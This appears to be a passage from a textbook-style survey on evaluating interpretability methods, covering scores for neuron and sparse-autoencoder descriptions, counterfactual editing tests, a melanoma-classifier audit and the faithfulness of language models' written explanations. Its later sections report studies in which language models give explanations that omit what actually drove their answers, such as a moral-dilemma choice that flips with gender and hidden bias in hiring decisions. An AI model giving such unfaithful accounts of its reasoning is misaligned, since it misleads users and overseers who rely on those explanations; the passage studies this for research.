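Published descriptions of neurons can be inaccurate even when they score well. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined 300 neurons whose descriptions from OpenAI had scored at least 0.8. They had a language model write sentences containing words that fit each description, and searched ordinary text for passages that activated the neuron. On average, precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50 and F1 was 0.56. One neuron described as "days of the week" responded to a sentence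 about a music class on Wednesday but not to one about grocery shopping on Thursday.

Huang and colleagues explain how a description that is too broad can earn a high score. Suppose a neuron responds to "2000" but not "2001", and its description is "2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used only five strongly activating texts and five random ones. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts contains it is about 0.5%, so the test will almost never reveal the error.

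### When similar texts don't activate the unit

Detection takes its positive examples from texts that already activated the unit, so it can fail to show that a unit responds to some texts about a topic but not to similar ones. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using any description. For each unit, they gave a language model 15 activating examples and had it write ten similar texts. The unit's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

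They applied the test to a sparse autoencoder with about a million units, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of the units they tested, 1,347 had description scores of at least 0.9. Most of these responded reliably to the new texts, but 82 (6%) responded to half of the texts or fewer, including 23 (1.7%) that responded to a fifth or fewer.

In a blind comparison, people judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a unit to be indistinguishable from its activating examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. When an indistinguishable text fails to activate the unit, the problem is probably in the unit, and no rewording of the description would fix it. One known cause is that a general unit, such as one for mathematics, may stay inactive when a more specific unit, such as one for algebra, activates instead.

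A faulty description can produce the same result. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a unit that the website Neuronpedia describes as responding to web development instructions. Texts written from that description didn't activate the unit at all, but texts written from a narrower one, which mentioned the programming language Dart, activated it strongly. The example was chosen to illustrate the strengths of the paper's own method, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

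Texts written to fit a description are good for showing that it is too broad, but Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying on them alone. Every text about cows and pigs would activate the animal unit, so the description "plural names of farm animals" would get a perfect score. Checking against texts that already activate the unit would show that the description leaves out wolves.

### One description for many units

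An accurate description may fit more than one unit. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) analysed the labels of 722 sparse-autoencoder units from two language models. There were only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the units shared theirs with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" alone applied to 101 units. Notes on some of them include differences that the label omits, such as responding mainly in algebra or in scientific writing.

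If n units share label a and there are N units in total, the average uncertainty that remains after reading a label is

$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a.$$

Given a unit's label, the remaining uncertainty about which unit it describes is 2.85 bits, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely units. Without the label, the uncertainty would be 9.5 bits, so the labels supply about 70% of the information needed to identify a unit.

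A detection score can't reveal this problem, because two units that fire on the same test texts and have the same description must get the same score. McCann proposes testing a description on pairs of texts, one that activates only the described unit and one that activates only a similar unit. The scorer should judge the first text a better fit. If "plural nouns" fits both units equally well, the scorer would be right only about half the time.

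People wrote the labels in this data set. McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap at least as much but did not test them. Shared labels are harmless for some purposes, such as finding out whether a model detects plural nouns, which takes only one good example. But someone who plans to switch off a particular unit needs to know what sets it apart from the other 100.

### How much the score depends on the test

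In July 2026, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues in Zurich measured how much scores for the same unit vary when the test changes (*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*). They studied sparse autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied the random draw of activating examples, the collection of texts, the model that wrote the description and the wording of the description. Their scoring methods included simulation, detection and fuzzing, which is a version of detection where the scorer judges whether marked words fit the description.

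The table shows the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between units. A value near 1 means a unit keeps roughly the same score relative to the others, and a value near 0 means its score depends almost entirely on the test. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
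|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Rewording a description had little effect on its simulation and detection scores, but drawing new examples reshuffled the scores almost completely. The kind of sparse autoencoder, which such scores are often used to compare, mattered much less than these choices. For simulation on Pythia, it accounted for less than 7% of the variation, while the random draw of examples accounted for 59%.

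Some of the dependence on the texts may be real, because a unit that responds to computer code will have little to respond to in Wikipedia. The BERT study also found that a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset. But the rankings changed even between two collections of general web text. Average scores varied much less. On Pythia, mean detection scores ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four collections, so an average over many units is more reliable than a list of the ten best.

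The choice of scorer matters too. Delisle and Tan had one language model describe the 100 most important units in a sparse autoencoder for Pythia-1.4B and another score the descriptions. They measured how often the scorer rated a random positive above a random negative; guessing would give 0.5. The rate was 0.551 when Qwen wrote the descriptions and Mistral scored them, and 0.669 when the models swapped roles.

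A flaw in the test can allow high scores without any description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia. The program that built them marked an average of 1.9 words or word fragments in positive texts and 3.6 in negative ones. A rule that was given the number of marks in the negative texts, and answered "yes" whenever a text had a different number, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. On 500 other units, a rule that did not need this number in advance scored 0.902, and the language models scored 0.844.

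This flaw doesn't seem to have raised the language models' scores, since removing it didn't change the average score of the one that Chen retested. Published rankings may therefore be unaffected. But a score of 0.84 is poor evidence for a description if counting marks scores higher.

Shuffling the descriptions among units gives a more useful baseline. A scoring model called Jev used the descriptions to predict the activations of 49 units on ordinary passages without the flaw. Its predictions had an average correlation with the actual activations of 0.331 when it used the real descriptions and 0.013 when it used shuffled ones. The real descriptions therefore contained information about their units, though they were far from complete.

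### Finding the source of a failure

A low score can mean that the description is bad, or that the unit has no clear meaning to describe. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool to help experts tell these cases apart. It covers 16,384 sparse-autoencoder units from the language model Gemma-2-9b. Each unit comes with 20 examples that activate it, ranging from weakly to strongly, along with descriptions by three language models and three scores for each description.

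The experts first compare similar units to find pairs that split one concept between them without a clear boundary. They then check whether the descriptions of each remaining unit match its examples. If they don't match, the experts decide whether the descriptions missed a pattern in the words themselves, such as a shared prefix, or in the context, such as a topic, or whether the examples have no pattern at all. They label a few units by hand and use a classifier to extend these judgments to the rest.

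The tool treats agreement among the three descriptions as a sign of reliability. But all three models could easily mislabel the animal unit as "plural nouns", and the tool's scores might not reveal the error because they are based on randomly chosen negative examples. The experts would be more likely to notice it, because they look for a pattern in the examples before they read the descriptions.

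### From when a unit fires to what it does

A unit can respond to a concept even if the network doesn't use that response. Huang and colleagues drew this distinction for machine-written descriptions in 2023, building on earlier work about information that networks encode but don't use. Their observational test, which gave the F1 of 0.56, checks whether a description matches the texts that activate a neuron. Their interventional test checks whether the concept affects the network's output through that neuron.

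For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. The researchers record a neuron's activation on this sentence, then run the model on "The year after 2023 is" and replace the neuron's activation with the recorded value. If the neuron carries the year, the model should output 2001 instead of 2024.

The researchers tried this with groups of neurons on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, neurons chosen for their descriptions had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. Those with number-related descriptions had somewhat more effect. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the concept in the test sentences had much larger effects, so the network contained suitable neurons that choosing by description missed. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer. This is weak evidence against any one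 description, because a neuron may contribute to a concept without changing the answer on its own.

Later experiments have had more success with small groups of units. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by changing five sparse-autoencoder units. The intervention also had to avoid responding to changes in a noun that wasn't the subject. They chose the five from the 50 units with the largest measured effects on the model's predictions. In three models, this never worked at first, because the top 50 contained many units that varied from one training run to the next. After the researchers excluded those units, the success rate rose to 9.0% for GPT-2, 31.9% for Pythia-1.4B and 4.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B. For Gemma-2-2B, it was 64% to 65% with or without the exclusion. The researchers didn't use descriptions to choose any of these units, so the results don't show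 that descriptions can find the right ones.

What activates a direction most closely matches what it produces when the direction was built to represent a known concept. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built directions for 334 concepts. For each, they took 48 texts that expressed the concept and 48 that didn't, and subtracted the model's average internal activity on the second group from its average on the first. Adding a direction to the model's activity steers its writing towards the concept. A language model that read eight texts written this way picked the right concept from ten options 85.6% of the time. It was right 95.8% of the time when it read texts that another model had written to activate the direction, but only 61.4% of the time when it read the texts from a large ordinary collection that activated the direction most strongly. The concept that activates these directions is therefore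 usually also the one they produce, but the best examples from ordinary text often don't make it clear.

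## Editing the input to check whether a feature changes the prediction

Comparing lists of cases only suggests which features drive the predictions. To test whether a feature does, one has to change it in the input and run the classifier again. Repeating this with many inputs makes it an experiment that compares the prediction for each input before and after the change.

### The paired test

The tester takes n cases that have the feature and makes a counterfactual edit of each, which is a copy that lacks the feature and otherwise stays as close to the original as possible. The change in score for case j is

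$$d_j = p(\text{class} \mid \text{edited}_j) - p(\text{class} \mid \text{original}_j).$$

The average of these changes estimates the feature's effect, and their standard deviation s shows how precise the estimate is. For a large sample, the 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

A negative average means the feature was pushing scores towards the class. If the interval includes zero, the direction of the effect is uncertain, but there may still be an effect.

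The mail filter described earlier scores a message 0.9 if it has a link, 0.4 if it has the word "free" but no link, and 0.1 otherwise. Of the 200 messages with "free", 120 also have a link. Replacing "free" with a neutral word does not change the scores of those 120 and lowers the scores of the other 80 by 0.3. The average change is −0.12, with an interval from −0.14 to −0.10. The test detects the effect even though no score crosses the threshold of 0.5.

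Pairing each original with its edited copy makes the test more precise because the large gap in score between messages with and without links cancels out. Treating the originals and copies as two unrelated groups would give the same average difference of −0.12, but the interval would be about three times as wide because that gap would count as noise.

A tester can also add the feature to cases that lack it, which may change the score by a quite different amount. Of the 800 messages without "free", 720 have no link, so adding the word raises the average score by 0.27. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, warn that there is no reason to expect the two effects to match, so a tester should choose the one that answers their question.

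### From association to effect

Ravuru and Srivastava built the paired test into UNMASK, their program for finding shortcuts in text classifiers. Their main experiment used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). A model can often guess the label from superficial signs. For example, the second sentence is more likely to contradict the first if it contains a word like "never".

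The language model GPT-4o read 5,000 pairs in small batches, without their labels, and proposed 625 patterns, each with a line of code to detect it. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checked the code against the examples and sent faulty code back for correction. The program merged duplicates, which left 172 patterns. It then tested how those patterns were associated with the true labels, repeated the test on held-out pairs, and kept the ten with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision. All ten passed the screen on cases whose true label contradicts the feature.

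Next, GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove a pattern without changing how the two sentences relate. The code for detecting the pattern confirmed that it was gone. Qwen3-32B then labeled the relation without being given the intended label, and the program rejected the edit if the two labels differed. GPT-4o received feedback on rejected edits and tried again. A person checked 100 accepted edits, half of them from a second data set, and found that 94 had kept the right label and 98 had properly removed the pattern.

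Ravuru and Srivastava counted a feature as confirmed if removing it lowered the score for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger initial training, three times each and reached the same verdict on each feature every time.

| Feature | Label | Odds ratio | Change in score (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
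|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| More than half the words shared | entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | yes | yes |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | yes | yes |
| Negation in second sentence | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| "Never", "nothing" or similar in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | yes | yes |
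| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| "There", "is" or similar, then "no" or "none" | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | yes | no |
| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | yes | no |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | no | no |

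The test confirmed nine features for BERT and six for RoBERTa. For the three confirmed only for BERT, RoBERTa's score changed by less than 3 points. Both models had learned from the same data, so the odds ratios were the same for both and could not have revealed this difference.

The result for the last feature is weak evidence. Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as a case in which a strong association in the data did not lead a model to use the feature, but the pattern is rare, and the accepted edits came from only 27 different originals. The estimated change of −7.4 points is larger than the changes for two features that the test confirmed for BERT with 75 and 78 originals. With 27 pairs, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. The published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −17 to +2 points, which includes both no effect and an effect as large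 as any in the table. Ravuru and Srivastava mention the low power but consider the result consistent with models that don't use the feature. It is equally consistent with a real effect that the test was too small to detect.

Many of these features occur together, and by default GPT-4o removes all the ones it finds in an example. In one pair, temples in Nepal can't take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". The edit changes this to say that the style "is unknown", which, along with a few other changes, removes four features at once. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the result measures the effect of the whole edit and treat it as an upper limit on what each feature contributes. This is correct if the features all push the score in the same direction. If one raises the score and another lowers it, removing both could change the score less than removing either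 alone.

In the second data set, which contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, removing interjections along with other features lowered BERT's toxicity score by 24.3 points in one training run. When the edits removed only the interjections, the effect was no longer significant (p = 0.068). The effects of the other nine features were significant under this stricter test.

### Whether a meaning-preserving edit can test a sentiment word

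UNMASK produced a very different result for film reviews. In each of two data sets, SST-2 and IMDB, ten features passed the statistical filters, nearly all of them lists of opinion words such as "bad", "worst" and "terrible". Five features in SST-2 and eight in IMDB had enough examples to test, and the test confirmed none of them. The average change in BERT's score was −0.26 points for SST-2 and −0.67 for IMDB.

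Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result because they think a working test should find nothing here. Opinion words correlate with the label because the task measures opinions, so they are not shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava also say that the models have learned to ignore these word lists.

Another possible explanation is that the classifier may respond just as strongly to whatever keeps the edited review negative. This is an inference from their method, and they didn't test it. An acceptable edit must remove every word on the list and keep the review negative. "The plot is terrible" might become "The plot is dreadful", because "dreadful" isn't on their lists. A classifier that only looks for negative words would give both sentences the same score. The instructions to GPT-4o forbid replacing a listed word with a synonym, but something in the new text still has to make the review negative.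 GPT-4o also doesn't always follow the ban, as when it changed "no one knows" to "is unknown".

An edit that preserves meaning can test whether a classifier treats "terrible" differently from other ways of saying the same thing. Because the edited review still expresses a bad opinion, testing whether the classifier responds to that opinion requires an edit that changes it, such as replacing "terrible" with "wonderful". CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews, includes human-written edits of this kind. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, used them to test probes of language models' internal activity. Reversing the opinion of the service moved the score of the most accurate service probes by 84% to 119% of the average gap between the scores of positive and negative reviews.

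In UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava also erased the directions for the eight IMDB features from BERT's internal representation, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 72%. This is some evidence that BERT uses the words, although the erasure probably removed much other information about sentiment too. Removing insults such as "idiot" from toxic comments lowered BERT's toxicity score by 66.8 points, even though the edits were supposed to keep the comments toxic, so requiring the label to stay the same doesn't guarantee a result near zero. The film-review result suggests that BERT doesn't depend on these particular words when others express the same opinion, but it doesn't show that BERT ignores them.

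### Generated images of skin lesions

Changing one feature of a photograph is harder than replacing a word. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to audit classifiers that detect melanoma, a skin cancer. Their generator draws a skin lesion from seven numbers, one for each feature on a checklist for diagnosing melanoma. The researchers raised one number from 0 to 1 while keeping the other six, the random starting noise and the target colour fixed. They recorded the change in the classifier's logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of melanoma.

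To test the audit, the researchers first applied it to control classifiers trained to detect a single known feature. They also trained a negative control on randomly shuffled melanoma labels. They compared the audit with TCAV, which tests for a named concept, and with observational attribution. Observational attribution predicts the classifier's score on real photographs from the measured amount of each feature, so it captures association.

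The audit failed its first test, which the researchers had set in advance. One control was supposed to detect a blue-whitish veil, a hazy area over the lesion. The researchers had trained it to separate the images with the highest veil labels from those with the lowest, but only 41 of 33,126 images had a veil label of at least 0.5, so the two groups barely differed in veil. They differed considerably in blood vessels and pigment network. In the audit, the control responded much more strongly to blood vessels and pigmentation than to the veil. TCAV passed this control, but its example images were chosen using the same flawed labels. A badly built control can therefore count against a method that correctly identifies what a classifier learned. The generator's veil setting also worked poorly, however, and may have contributed to the failure.

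Rahman and colleagues then built better controls for four features. They matched each image that had a high value for the feature to one that had a low value but the same melanoma label and similar values for the other six features. They trained four classifiers per feature and checked whether each method identified the right one.

| Method | Matched controls recovered |
|---|---|
| Audit with generated images | 16 of 16 |
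| TCAV, the researchers' version | 11 of 16 |
| TCAV, from the software library Captum | 0 of 3 |
| Observational attribution | 16 of 16 |

The same model had supplied the labels for both the generator and these controls, so its errors could have made the two agree. The researchers therefore built new controls with labels from a second model. The audit recovered all 12 new controls, which covered three features. There were too few image pairs to test the fourth feature, regression structures (scar-like or faded areas). The check isn't fully independent because both models learned from the same expert-labelled images.

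The perfect score for observational attribution is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because matching removes most of the correlation between features, and correlated features are what mislead an observational method. On the actual melanoma classifiers, where features do occur together, observational attribution gave the largest weight to blood vessels, while the audit found a large effect for pigmentation and almost none for blood vessels.

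The negative control was also misleading. The audit's largest effect on it was only 2.3% of the typical value for a melanoma classifier, but this classifier's logits hardly varied for any image, and adjusting for that raised the figure to 47%. The researchers then trained 17 more classifiers on shuffled labels, and 13% of the significance tests on all 18 were positive. Four of the 18 would have passed as pigmentation detectors. The size of the lead separated most of the real controls from these classifiers. The lead is the effect of the target feature minus the next largest effect, divided by the normal spread of the classifier's logits. This measure worked for blood vessels, pigment network and all but one of the pigmentation controls, but not for regression structures.

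The pigmentation result for the melanoma classifiers held up under these checks. Raising the pigmentation setting increased the logit in all 15 classifiers trained on the main data set, by an average of 3.12, which multiplies the predicted odds of melanoma by about 23. It had a similar effect on six classifiers trained on other images. After adjusting for each classifier's spread, the average effect was about four times as large as for classifiers trained on shuffled labels. The effect of regression structures did not replicate on the second data set.

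Raising the pigmentation setting also changed other features, so its effect on the classifiers cannot be attributed to pigmentation alone. The setting increased the measured veil by 7.2 standard deviations, more than twice its effect on pigmentation. In a later analysis, though, the veil accounted for only 3% to 18% of the effect on the classifiers, while pigmentation and colour accounted for more. Side effects can also hide part of a classifier's response to a feature. The blood-vessel setting reduced other features that the classifiers associate with melanoma, which cancelled part of their response to the vessels.

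### Inputs unlike the training data

The simplest edit is to delete the feature, but this can produce inputs unlike any the classifier saw in training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a BERT model trained to label single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, someone replaces it with BERT's placeholder for a hidden word. The placeholder never appeared in the training data for this task, so the score the model gives it depends largely on chance and on the developer's settings. Suppose two equally accurate models both give "awful" a score of 0.95 for negative sentiment. If one scores the placeholder 0.9 and the other 0.2, "awful" seems to matter fifteen times as much to the second model.

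Other researchers had objected that when a feature is replaced and the score falls, one can't tell whether the model lost information or the input was strange. Hase and colleagues reply that this is not ambiguous for a particular trained model, because replacing the feature changed the score. They think the problem is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and the score for a strange input may not reflect that.

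Researchers compared five ways of removing words by measuring how well models kept their accuracy after a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words were removed. Accuracy held up best when the researchers replaced the words with a placeholder or blocked the model's attention to them. Deleting the words was up to about 5 points worse than the better of these two methods. Replacing the words' internal representations with zeros was up to 10 points worse than using the placeholder.

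A more effective remedy is to train the classifier on such inputs. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each training example with at least half of its words removed at random. This improved accuracy on inputs with missing words by up to 22.9 points and lowered it on ordinary inputs by 0.7 points. But it produces a new model, so it doesn't help someone who has to audit a classifier already in use. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) proposes adjusting only the final classification layer, which leaves most of the original model unchanged.

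Another option is to keep the model and make the edit more natural, for example by rewriting a sentence so that it still reads well without the word. A person or a generator usually has to make these edits, and may change other parts of the input too.

### Edits that change too much

Language models tend to tidy up text even when told to change nothing else. Reber and colleagues found this when they tested reward models, which score the quality of an AI system's answers. In a set of film reviews, they added typos only to those that began with a vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote those reviews so that they no longer began with a vowel, it also corrected the typos. In one case the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as though the reward model gave lower scores to reviews that begin with a vowel.

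To correct for this, the researchers rewrite the text twice. GPT-4o restores the opening vowel in the corrected review, and the researchers compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both rewrites are free of typos. In the example, both score −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel is zero. Across the whole experiment, the estimate from single rewrites became less accurate as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

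Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on whether the rewrite adds or removes the feature, and they must add to the score independently of the feature. The first assumption would fail if GPT-4o used livelier language when making a review positive and plainer language when making one negative. The livelier language would then appear in only one of the two rewrites, so its effect would not cancel.

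A second precaution is to have other models inspect the edits. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), one model judges each rewrite, a stronger one tries once to correct any that fail, and the program discards those that fail again. Klein required two judges to agree, and they accepted between 13% and 93% of the edits, depending on the feature. With strict filtering, the cases that remain may not be typical, because they are the ones that are easy to edit. Some errors also get through. Klein wanted to add or remove negation without changing the opinion, but turning "not good" into "bad" makes a review harsher. Two language models later judged that 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits had altered the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had damaged the text.

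Klein also used placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms and leave the feature unchanged. These show how much the score moves simply because the text changed. In one comparison, negation edits typically moved the score by 7% to 9% of the gap between the classes, compared with 3% for placebo edits. An effect no larger than the placebo's would be poor evidence that the feature matters.

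Image generators bring similar problems, as with the altered mug shots. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that changed hair colour, gender and make-up in a single edit of a face. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026), one generator altered brain scans and skin images so that a classifier labelled them diseased, but it turned very different originals into nearly identical pictures. Such pictures may show more about how the generator works than about the classifier.

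Kelly and colleagues edit images without a generator. Given a healthy-looking image, their program finds a similar one that the classifier labels diseased, identifies the pixels that were enough for that prediction, and gradually shifts a small area of the healthy-looking image towards those pixels' values until the prediction changes. This succeeded for 85% of brain scans and 67% of skin images within tight limits on how far an image could change. The method needs a varied set of diseased images. It shows that a small change is enough to flip the prediction, but the change may not correspond to any feature a doctor could name. To test a named feature, a tester still has to edit that feature, measure what else changed, and try the same edits on control classifiers, as in the melanoma audit.

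### Features that matter only together

Even a perfect edit can miss a feature that drives the prediction if it changes only one feature. For example, removing the link from a message won't change the prediction if the attachment alone is enough to get the message flagged. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) notes that experiments on parts inside a neural network have the same weakness, since one part may take over when another stops working. It suggests disabling a known cause first and then testing the others.

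If there are only two suspected features, one can test all four versions of a message. With f₁₁ as the score when both features are present, f₁₀ and f₀₁ as the scores with only one, and f₀₀ as the score with neither, the interaction is

$$f_{11} - f_{10} - f_{01} + f_{00}.$$

This is zero if each feature adds a fixed amount to the score regardless of the other.

| Filter | Both | Link only | Attachment only | Neither | Interaction |
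|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.4 for each feature | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Flags messages with either | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Flags messages with both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Flags messages with exactly one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

With ten features there are 1,024 versions of each message, so in practice one has to choose which combinations to test, such as features that often occur together.

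Sometimes one cause keeps another from operating, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) calls preemption. Suppose a lender's program rejects all women and checks only men's credit records. A woman with bad credit applies and is rejected. If someone changes only her gender in the application, the program checks her credit and rejects her for that instead, so gender seems not to matter. The formal remedy is to change her gender while holding fixed the fact that she hadn't failed a credit check. A tester who can't control the program's internal steps can get the same information by changing the gender of applicants with good credit.

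Changing features one at a time can also create impossible cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found inconsistent examples in a data set whose makers had changed one concept without changing related ones. For example, a pregnant woman's medical record makes little sense if only her sex is changed. Editing the related details as well makes the record believable, but the change in score is then due to the whole group of edits, as it was when UNMASK removed several word patterns together. It is worth running both versions if they are available, because when they agree, neither the odd record nor the extra edits are likely to explain the result.

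## When the explanation is a sentence or a name

A language model can act as a classifier and explain each answer in a sentence, such as "I flagged this message because it offers a free gift". The sentence names the feature, so nobody has to read a heat map or work out what ten photographs have in common. But the model writes this sentence the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that the feature it names drove the answer.

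A classifier's name describes what its makers wanted it to detect, but the classifier may respond to something else. An alarm from a "lie detector" for language models therefore doesn't establish that the model lied, even though the name suggests that explanation.

### Checking written reasons against a simpler classifier

Written reasons tend to look right to people. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked language models to pick the words that justified a label, then compared their choices with words that people had marked. On short biographies of medical workers, Llama 3's choices had an overlap score of 0.59, compared with 0.39 for the best attribution method and 0.22 for random words. But the words that models picked were generally less faithful, meaning that hiding them changed the model's prediction less often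 than hiding the words that attribution methods found.

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, tried a different comparison. The language model DeepSeek-R1 labelled film reviews as positive or negative (IMDB), news articles by topic (AG News) and short descriptions by type, such as album or company (WikiOntology). It explained every label. Patil also trained linear classifiers on the same kinds of text. With such a classifier, one can read off how much each word contributes to a class in a given text:

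$$\text{contribution} = \text{prominence of the word in the text} \times \text{weight of the word for the class}.$$

Words that contribute positively are supporting evidence, and words that contribute negatively are contradicting evidence. Patil took up to the five strongest words of each kind and counted how many appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation.

| Dataset | Supporting words mentioned, label right | Supporting words mentioned, label wrong | Contradicting words mentioned, label right | Contradicting words mentioned, label wrong |
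|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology | 51.5% | 30.2% | 12.0% | 21.1% |
| AG News | 53.4% | 47.2% | 15.4% | 24.7% |
| IMDB | 27.7% | 21.2% | 13.0% | 19.8% |

Explanations of correct labels mentioned more supporting words and fewer contradicting ones on all three datasets. However, the supporting words come from the linear classifier, while the explanations come from DeepSeek-R1, and a word with a large weight in one model may have no effect in the other. Patil therefore presents the figures as a measure of agreement with outside evidence, not of faithfulness.

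The pattern for wrong labels may also have a simpler cause. In the detailed description of the method, words count as supporting or contradicting the linear classifier's prediction, which can differ from DeepSeek-R1's label. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 wrongly labels a review positive because of the word "delightful", and the linear classifier correctly labels it negative. An explanation that faithfully cites "delightful" then counts as citing contradicting evidence. Some of the asymmetry could therefore arise even if every explanation were faithful.

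Patil tested whether the words affect DeepSeek-R1's predictions by removing them from the news articles. Accuracy was 84.8% without the supporting words, 85.4% without the same number of random words and 87.7% without the contradicting words. So the contradicting words caused some of its errors. Removing the supporting words made little difference, although the model's explanations mentioned about half of them. Other words in the articles may have been enough to identify the topic.

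### Measuring whether a reason helps prediction

A more direct test is the one that Hase and Bansal used with people, which is whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to changed inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied this test to 18 language models in February 2026, with other language models making the predictions. It works as follows:

1. A model reads a description, for example of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
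2. The researchers find another patient in the same dataset who differs in at most two recorded features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first case, the first model's answer and the new patient. It predicts what the first model will say about the new patient.
4. The predictor makes the same prediction again, this time with the explanation.
5. The first model answers the question about the new patient, which shows whether each prediction was right.

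The measure, called normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 75% to 80%, the gain is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. A gain of 1 means every prediction made with the explanations is right, and a negative gain means the explanations lower the predictor's accuracy.

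The study used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets and averaged the results over five predictors. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. It also varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas about traffic accidents to 43% for diabetes.

A sensible explanation might help a predictor even if it comes from a model that has no information about how the first model reached its answer. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and for Gemma 3 models from 35.0% to 33.2%. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families tested, which suggests that they contain some information that an unrelated model lacks. But the unrelated models' explanations still produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of it doesn't depend on a model having special access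 to its own reasons.

Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations were badly misleading, in that all five predictors made wrong predictions after seeing them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

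An explanation can also improve predictions while leaving out a driving feature. Suppose a language model decides loan applications mainly by debt but sometimes favours members of one religion, and its explanations mention only debt. Without the explanations, a predictor correctly predicts the model's decisions on 80 of 100 related applications. With them, it corrects 10 of its 20 errors, a gain of 0.5, which is higher than any of the 18 models achieved. It still gets the other 10 wrong because religion decided them. If all 100 applicants had the same religion, the omission wouldn't affect the gain.

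An explanation can help even if it cites a feature that the classifier ignores. For example, citing "free" would help with the mail filter if messages that lose the word usually lose their link too. Drawing the related cases from real data keeps them realistic, but it also preserves some of these associations between features.

### Influences that the written reasoning omits

Researchers can find out what an explanation omits by changing one feature of the input and reading the reasons given for both answers. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this with hiring decisions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave language models real résumés with names that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate.

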